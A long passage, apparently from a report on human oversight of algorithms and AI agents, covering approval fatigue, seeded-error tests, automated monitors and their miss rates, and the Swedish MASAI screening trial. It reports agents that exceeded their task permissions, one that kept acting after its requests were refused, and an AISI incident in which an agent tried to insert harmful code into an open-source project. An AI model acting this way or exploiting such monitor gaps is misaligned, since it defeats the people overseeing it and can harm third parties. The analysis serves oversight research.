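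A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase alone doesn't show how much of it came from the algorithm, the targets or some other policy.

### Approving targets in Gaza

The most serious claim about rushed approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of armed groups. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with such systems.

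According to these officers, the military checked a sample of Lavender's results early in the war, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved its wide use. If that figure is right, about one suggested target in ten was an error. Officers reviewing a suggested target often spent about 20 seconds on it before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check could catch the system selecting a woman by mistake, but not most other errors, such as selecting a civilian man whose behaviour resembled a fighter's.

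One officer described handling dozens of targets a day in this way. Even 60 checks of 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes, so a lack of time can't fully explain such short checks, unless the officers had a great deal of other work. The sources also described pressure from above to produce more targets. If their account is accurate, commanders had decided that a brief check was enough, and more time would not have changed what the officers were ordered to look for.

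The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The Guardian published the officers' accounts at the same time, but Abraham had supplied them, so its report was not independent confirmation. Six people describing similar practices is meaningful evidence, particularly when they describe their own conduct unfavourably, but it can't establish how common 20-second checks were across the military. Logs showing the time of each approval and the evidence the officer opened could settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not released them.

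### Records, testimony and allegations

The table separates what records show, what people have described, and what remains an allegation. Some of the company records are internal documents that journalists obtained, so outsiders have seen only a selection.

| Pressure | Records | Testimony | Allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Polish caseloads and interview lengths; Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial | Spanish police unions on workload; Israeli officers on 20-second checks | That Cigna's quick reviews broke the law |
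| Targets | Poland's bonus payments for job centres | STAT's account of UnitedHealth's 1% target; Israeli officers on demands for more targets | That UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict led to wrongful denials |
| Penalties for a wrong override | Poland's written justifications and logging of changes | Polish staff's fear of their supervisors | That UnitedHealth disciplined and fired staff who departed from projections |
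| Long runs without visible error | None in these cases | Experts' accounts of operators reviewing AI agents | None in these cases |

Time pressure is the best documented, probably because software logs how long people take. Fear is much harder to document, because a counsellor who decides not to change a result because a supervisor might object leaves the same record as one who agrees with it. The evidence on long runs without errors comes mainly from experiments, since an office that has noticed no errors has little reason to investigate whether its staff have stopped looking for them.

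Even good records establish only that reviewers were under pressure. To measure the effect, an organisation would have to compare how many errors similar reviewers miss under different caseloads, targets or penalties. The Polish and Spanish figures, the insurance cases and the officers' accounts from Gaza don't allow that comparison. Even without it, a 1.2-second review is inadequate, because nobody can assess a medical claim in that time.

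## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can read?

An AI agent is a system, usually based on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using other software along the way. A doctor who signs denials in 1.2 seconds could slow down and read the files, but slowing down may not be enough for someone who oversees an agent, because there is no single decision to review.

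Suppose the council replaces its fraud score with an agent and tells it to clear a backlog of income discrepancies. The agent opens a claimant's file, queries the tax database, emails the employer, corrects the income record, suspends the payment and moves on to the next file. If it takes 300 actions an hour and the officer needs a minute to check each one, an hour of its work takes five hours to review. Rare mistakes also add up. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will finish a 50-action task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

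Many of these actions are harder to judge than a fraud flag, which is either right or wrong. An email to an employer, for example, has no single correct version to compare it with. The officer can restore an income record but can't unsend an email telling an employer about a fraud inquiry. Actions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. The agent may be allowed to read bank statements and to write to employers, but nobody meant it to tell an employer what the statements contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval prompts, takes its title from this problem.

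The person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who gave it the task and wants it finished, so every check delays their own work. The stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is also of little use to someone who is 200 actions behind the agent.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents outpace the people overseeing them and also make those people worse at overseeing.

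They argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, so people fall back on quick judgments and approve. Overseers also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned. They add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. Because tired people tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries and make the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

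The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Decades of experiments, mostly with systems simpler than agents, support the claim that people accept wrong suggestions and lose track of a process when they only watch it. The evidence of skill loss, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who supervised an agent. It is reasonable to expect similar skill loss in developers who stop writing code and only approve it, but the studies do not fully support the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer."

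Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop from research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them more often. They reason that training agents on the approvals of tired overseers could reward similar behaviour. They call the loop "potential" and do not present a case of it happening. For evidence on agents in particular, they rely heavily on interviews and self-reports, including a study that Passi co-wrote.

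One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be hard. Finding out whether it is happening requires evidence of what overseers do, and most of that evidence comes from software developers.

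### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents to write software. The developers restricted an agent before it started, drafted a plan with it, and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched it work, possibly because they had split their projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

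Developers found the code difficult to review because they hadn't written it. After asking the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Some still did this for important work, and one developer approved every line. But many took shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know, so they skipped the check where they were least able to notice a mistake.

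They also treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what happened in between did not matter. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent can depart from a sensible plan. The council's agent might plan to compare each claimant's payslips with the tax record, find that it can't open the payslips, and divide the yearly income by 12 instead. An officer who approved the plan would have no reason to suspect this. Another developer in the study had seen an agent make an important technical decision and then, hours later, forget it and make a different one.

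Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype that nobody depends on, but less so for software that pays benefits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which makes it harder to watch them and review their work.

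In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so many were at least focusing on the riskier requests. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people were. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of 16 users read prompts carefully and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

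Reading carefully doesn't always help, because an approval prompt usually shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Whoever approves the request authorises everything in the script, even though the prompt doesn't display the script's contents.

The effect of refusing a request can be just as unclear. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for.

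### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests to approve an AI system's actions.

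The rate alone can't establish that, just as the benefits officer's 97 confirmations out of 100 couldn't. Most commands are safe, and the rate also excludes everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when it asks about something they can understand and care about. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

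Anthropic ran a seeded error test, which places a known error in the workflow to measure whether overseers catch it. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

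The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands faster from the start. The decline also happened within one session, so it doesn't show the lasting loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, and Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. Even so, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because it measures how often people missed dangerous commands they could have caught.

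The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. A person who clicks through everything therefore adds almost nothing to a fairly good automated check. They might add more if they had to review only a few doubtful actions instead of hundreds of ordinary ones.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For another group of 44 people, an automated check allowed eight legitimate actions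 and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the task.

The check flagged all seven actions that needed attention, but people still approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Some people may have wanted the extra actions. More than 80% in both groups allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call a failure of oversight. The money and messages also weren't real. Still, referring the right cases to a person isn't enough if the person doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, that the agent has exceeded its task.

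### A harmful change that a person stopped

Sometimes a human reviewer does prevent harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran 122 tests of agents' ability to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. A human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the tests.

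The maintainer was better placed than most people who approve an agent's actions. The agent was not working for the maintainer, who had nothing to gain from its success, and the change could not enter the project without approval. A developer who is waiting for an agent to finish and has already clicked "allow" 50 times has neither advantage.

AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A single refusal also can't show how often maintainers would catch such a change.

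AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped all the tests within an hour. AISI is now adding tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### From approving actions to setting limits

Many agent developers are replacing human approval of each action with limits on what the agent can do, automated checks for routine actions, and human review of exceptions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) follow Baum and Laux in counting the choice of limits before a system runs as a form of oversight in itself.

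Limits on what an agent can do still work when nobody is paying attention. If the council's agent can't send email, it can't send a damaging email, however tired the officer is. Developers often impose limits with a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent away from other files and networks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox protects people only if somebody has configured it correctly, and an agent that needs the tax database must have some access outside the sandbox.

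People also seem reluctant to commit to limits in advance. Yan had a third group of 35 people set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most decisions. When the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% for the people who reviewed everything. The comparison is less reliable because Yan recruited some of the third group separately, but it suggests that an organisation should set the firmest limits itself instead of leaving them to each user.

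Automated checks, like human overseers, need a threshold for intervening. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had done more than the user authorised, and on 10,000 ordinary actions. The version it released missed 17% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. A quicker and more suspicious version missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5%. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, those rates mean about 40 needless interruptions versus 850. Software can apply either threshold, but somebody has to decide how many needless interruptions to accept to prevent one more dangerous action.

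In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If the officer tells the council's agent to "tidy up" old claims, an automated check may register that deleting them is irreversible and still treat the instruction as permission. This is partly a technical weakness, but the officer also never decided or said whether "tidy up" included deleting, so no monitor could reliably infer it.

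Claude Code returns control to the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that instead reviews sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious sessions to people. This system can cover far more sessions than human reviewers could, but it may find harm only after it has happened, as OpenAI's review of old records did with the Medicare portal breach.

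Monitors can also miss failures that their designers didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. In 2026, outside testing also found gaps in one laboratory's internal monitoring. Automated monitors can therefore replace only part of human review, and people still have to test the monitors, investigate what they flag and decide when to switch an agent off.

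That work can be dull and discouraging. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer had used it to update the assistant only once, wanting to know first how good the feedback was. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for the lack of a connection between what overseers report and what the system does. Eight tutors are a small sample, but anyone who reviews an agent's logs could face the same problem.

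Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the council, suspending a payment would be such a change. If ten of the agent's 300 actions each hour are suspensions, and the officer spends six minutes checking each against the payslips, the review takes the full hour. One officer could just about keep up, provided that the council has set limits on the other 290 actions and somebody else is checking that the agent stays within them.

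## Which measures make oversight more effective?

Giving the officer enough time to check each suspension is one of many ways an organisation can support its overseers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists about 40 measures, including defined roles, a maximum workload, the right to stop a system without reprisal, a way to settle disagreements, a second reviewer for serious decisions, a record of every override, and tests with planted errors.

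The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess their own arrangements, and says it is not a formal test of compliance. A council that ticked every box would show that it has the recommended features, but not that they help its officers catch more wrong flags. The evidence for the measures ranges from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women to lessons from a single accident.

The EDPS also warns against using oversight to compensate for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an organisation should deal with the risks before using it.

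### Roles, workload and stop authority

An organisation can define the oversight role by writing down who oversees the system, what that person must check, and that they may override it. This should prevent two overseers from each assuming that the other is checking. It may also help a single overseer decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they wanted a clearer understanding of their role and tasks. The study did not test whether a clearer role would have helped them find more grading errors.

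A workload quota limits how many cases an overseer handles in a shift, so that each gets a proper check. The European Data Protection Supervisor doesn't suggest a number, because the right one depends on the task. A council officer who has six hours to check flagged benefit claims and needs six minutes for each would have a quota of 60. The council must also decide what happens to claims beyond the quota. Unless payments on those claims continue until somebody has checked the flags, the quota protects the officer but not the claimants.

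Under the checklist, people should also have no other tasks while they oversee a system. The flight-simulator experiment supports this, since participants missed many more failures when they also had to steer. The argument for quotas rests mostly on arithmetic, which can show that a check is impossible in the time available but not that people will use extra time well.

Giving staff the authority to stop a system addresses faults that affect many cases at once. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority, after the factory practice of letting workers halt the assembly line, and wants a formal mechanism that protects operators who use it from reprisal. Knight Capital's losses strongly support this, since its staff could see that something was wrong but had no guidance on when to disconnect the system. But one disaster can't show how often staff would use this authority, or how often they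 would stop a system that was working properly.

Reviewers may be afraid to reject an output even with a written promise that they won't be punished. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, recommends telling reviewers explicitly in their training that they can reject an output without negative consequences. It also cites a Polish job centre counsellor who remembered a trainer saying the opposite. The trainer, who had helped design the profiling tool, warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

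### Recording overrides

A log of overrides can reveal a fault that no single officer could see. If 30 officers each reject one flag because of back wages, each may think the case was unusual, but an analyst who reads all 30 reasons will probably suspect the software. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override.

The same log can discourage people from overriding the system, which may help explain why Polish counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. The AP warns that monitoring can have this effect, depending partly on how an organisation carries it out and explains it to staff.

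The council could reduce the problem by requiring officers to choose a short reason for confirming a flag as well as for rejecting one. Disagreement would then no longer be the only choice that created extra work. The council could also see from the log what officers had relied on when they confirmed a wrong flag. The requirement would slow down every case, so the council would have to lower its quota to match.

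### A second reviewer

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or seriously affect someone's rights. It gives the withdrawal of funds as an example, so stopping a benefit payment would probably count. A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses through fatigue or a personal blind spot.

The 2025 paper from the EDPS describes two ways to have a second person review a decision. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both decide without knowing what the other thinks, so neither judgment influences the other.

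Breast screening provides the most experience with independent double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which two radiologists interpret each set of images independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. Double reading with arbitration typically finds 6% to 15% more cancers than a single reader does. The gain would be 20% if each reader found 80% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated. The smaller gain suggests that readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, although arbitration may also dismiss a few that one of them had found.

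Two benefits officers who see the same fraud score would have another reason to make the same mistakes. The council could hide the score from one of them, so that at least one judgment did not depend on the software.

When independent reviewers disagree and there is no rule for deciding, the more senior person may win, or the software's answer may stand because it is the default. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker, with escalation to senior management where necessary, for disagreements between two people or between a person and a system that reports high confidence. It also suggests recording how often reviewers agree, although a high agreement rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether they were careful.

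### Planted errors

Airport security has long used a form of seeded error test. Screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun in the X-rays of bags they check. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the weapon, then gives the screener feedback.

Threat image projection (TIP) adds fictional threats to the X-ray images that airport screeners check. This makes threats less rare, which helps because people miss a larger share of rare items than common ones. TIP also gives screeners feedback that real bags seldom provide. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

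*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the threats that software projected onto X-ray images. The researchers then had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. The ratings indicated that 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the threat appeared to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. This problem was much more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

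The 88% therefore probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If they caught every unrealistic image, an 88% overall rate means they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, and a well-hidden real weapon could be even harder to catch. The score is more useful for comparing screeners, since Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test. Their own study measured how realistic the images were and did not compare screeners with and without TIP, so it supports TIP as a measuring tool more than as a way to improve detection.

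The council could plant a fictitious claimant whose file contains a wrong fraud flag and a payslip showing back wages. If the officer confirmed the flag, nobody would lose money. The EDPS recommends such tests only when they don't harm individuals or the operator's performance. The tests are also limited to faults that somebody has thought of. An officer might catch every planted case of back wages and miss an error caused by last month's software update.

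The AP compares planted errors to mystery shopping. It also suggests that organisations keep reviewers alert by adding some randomly chosen people to the cases the software selected. An officer who knows that some files were chosen at random can't treat a file's presence in the pile as evidence of fraud.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An early experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing people its suggestion and an explanation.

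Participants gave the worst ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An office that introduced cognitive forcing might therefore annoy its staff and give the least help to the people who most need it.

In a later heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues found no overall improvement. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a reviewer who becomes more sceptical of all advice will follow less of the bad advice but may not be more accurate overall. The tasks and participants also differed, so neither experiment shows what would happen in a benefits office.

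Asking reviewers to answer first is a useful way to measure how much an algorithm influences them, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The AP suggests having reviewers make several decisions before the algorithm does and comparing the results. If officers disagree with the software on 20% of files when they answer first, but on only 3% when they see the score first, the score is influencing many of their decisions. Someone would have to investigate the files to learn whether those decisions are better as a result. The EDPS similarly recommends testing operators periodically without the system, which could also reveal a loss of skill.

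### Sweden's breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for a complete oversight arrangement comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

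In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Two radiologists also read any mammogram the software failed to score. Every mammogram therefore had at least one human reader, and software failures led to more human review.

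Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This resembles cognitive forcing, except that they did not have to record an answer first. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

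The trial also had an intervention threshold. When the AI placed a mammogram in roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists were supposed to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, so they evidently felt free to disagree with the AI, though that percentage alone doesn't show that they were right to dismiss the rest.

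*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which add data on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
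| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group. That range stays below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the result met their standard for being no worse.

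Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also can't show which part of the arrangement helped, because it compared the arrangement as a whole with standard screening. Hernström and colleagues think the scores may have helped by showing radiologists where cancer was more likely, so that they examined high-risk images more closely and raised fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, partly from the test results of the women they called back.

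### Why MASAI may not transfer to welfare or policing

MASAI had good information about who had cancer. Pathology reports showed which of the women called back by radiologists had cancer, and later diagnoses revealed the cancers that radiologists had missed. By contrast, if the council wrongly stops a payment and the claimant doesn't appeal, the error may never appear in its records. Policing has a further difficulty, because police action changes the outcome. If patrols prevent an attack on a woman whom VioGén rated as high risk, the rating may look wrong even though it was right.

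The consequences of a mistaken flag also differ. If radiologists call a woman back by mistake, she goes through worrying and perhaps unpleasant tests, but these come before any cancer treatment. If a benefits officer confirms a flag by mistake, the rent money stops straight away, and a mistaken facial recognition match can put someone in jail.

MASAI's radiologists were also well prepared. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience reading screening images, and all of them could see the whole mammogram. They had no reason to prefer the AI's answer to the correct one. An officer with a savings target and no payslip to check is in a very different position. The trial is limited evidence even about medicine, because it covered only one country, one AI product and one make of mammography machine.

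A council could still use parts of the design. It could send the flags that might do the most harm to two officers, have a person check any file the software couldn't score, and follow up claimants later to find errors. It should not conclude from MASAI that it can halve its staff. The Swedish programme went from two expert readers to one for most women, whereas a council that starts with one officer per file would leave many claimants with none.

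### What a better screen can change

An overseer's interface is easier to change than their workload or authority. In their October 2026 study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues made six changes after the first two months. They added a conversation filter and a page for sharing examples, and they let tutors save a conversation for later, message a student, and receive comments on their own feedback. The sixth change was the only update to the AI assistant, and it mainly told the assistant to give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

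After the changes, all but one of the tutors gave higher ratings on questions about mastery, such as how well they understood their role and its effect. But for most, their sense of connection to other people stayed the same or fell, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors notice how isolated the work was. The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for statistical tests. The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

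The tutors' experience shows a limit of workload quotas. They found the amount of work manageable from the start, but one still called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

The tutors also lacked a shared standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. A screen can show tutors where they disagree, but as Faas and colleagues argue, someone in charge has to decide on the standard. Until then, there is no agreed definition of an error, so nobody can count the errors that tutors miss.

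Making oversight more interesting can also make it less effective. Several tutors liked learning from the assistant's answers, which gave them a reason to read carefully. But a tutor who learns how to explain statistics from the assistant may become less able to notice when its explanations are poor.

### How to measure oversight

To find out whether one of these measures works, an organisation has to test its overseers before and after introducing it. The two most important figures are the share of the system's errors that overseers catch and the share of its correct outputs that they override. The inequality for when review does more good than harm uses the same two figures.

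Either figure can mislead without the other. Suppose one officer catches 90% of planted errors but rejects 30% of correct flags, while another catches 70% and rejects only 2%. In 1,000 flags with 50 errors, the first officer fixes 45 errors and creates 285 new ones, while the second fixes 35 and creates 19. Even if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the second officer's mistakes do about half as much harm in total. A manager who ranked officers by planted errors caught would reward the wrong officer. To avoid this, the council can also plant files that look suspicious but contain a correct flag.

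Small tests are also imprecise. An officer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors scores 60%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. The council could use that result to plan training, but shouldn't discipline someone for scoring a few points lower than a colleague.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Plant known errors and investigate a sample of accepted outputs | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Reject anything unusual, or warn colleagues about the test files |
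| Wrong overrides | Investigate a sample of overrides and plant correct outputs | The right answer may be unclear or emerge only months later | Override only the most obvious errors |
| Review time | Log the time spent and the evidence opened | A long review may mean a slow computer or a confused reviewer | Leave a file open while doing something else |
| Outcomes of escalations | Track each warning until someone decides and replies | A lack of warnings may mean that staff are afraid to raise them | Close warnings quickly as "no fault found" |

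Averages are especially unhelpful for review time. An officer who spends almost 12 minutes on half the files and ten seconds on the rest has an average of six minutes, which looks like a proper check of each. The council should look at the shortest reviews and at whether the officer opened the payslip. A minimum time for each file would be easy to enforce, but officers would mostly learn to wait before clicking.

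To test an escalation path, the council could give an officer a fictitious fault to report and measure how long it takes to get a decision and a reply. It could also reopen a random sample of warnings that managers dismissed. If several turn out to describe real faults, a fast average response time doesn't show that the path works.

The faults an audit finds also depend on which decisions are sampled. The EDPS gives the example of an organisation auditing 10% of its decisions. If 4,000 decisions include 40 about seasonal workers, a random 10% sample will contain only about four of those, too few to reveal most faults that affect them. The earlier EDPS paper recommends examining high-risk and low-confidence cases more closely and ensuring that samples represent different groups. It also points out that sampling finds errors only after they have affected someone.

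The council's closest equivalent to counting interval cancers would be to thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases a few months after they closed, and count the wrongly stopped payments that nobody had caught. Officers would find this hard to game because they wouldn't know which cases would be reopened. It would be slow and expensive, but it would measure how many people oversight had failed to protect.

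## Should the law keep relying on human oversight?

None of the 41 oversight policies Green surveyed in 2022 required an agency to test whether people could oversee an algorithm before adopting it. Green argues that governments should stop using human oversight as their main safeguard. But catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, and some of the other reasons may be easier to defend.

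### Green's case against the mandate

Green first argues that people can't reliably do the job. Besides the evidence on detection, Green cites the example of London police, who judged live facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

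An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) suggests that this mismatch is getting worse. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get roughly 65% right, while the best AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026.

That gap matters less in the benefits office, where the officer only has to open a payslip the software never used, not predict better than the software. It matters more when the person and the software have the same information. Wilson and colleagues highlight a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combining people with an AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where it wasn't. Overseers may therefore help least when a system outperforms people, which is also when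 an agency has most reason to buy it.

Green then argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In the COMPAS case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the risk scores, but allowed judges to use the scores because they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. By relying on judges' discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to use.

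Finally, the mandate shifts blame to front-line staff, who become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective deserved some of the blame for leaving important facts out of the warrant application. But the department's leaders had chosen a technology that the chief himself thought would misidentify people 96% of the time.

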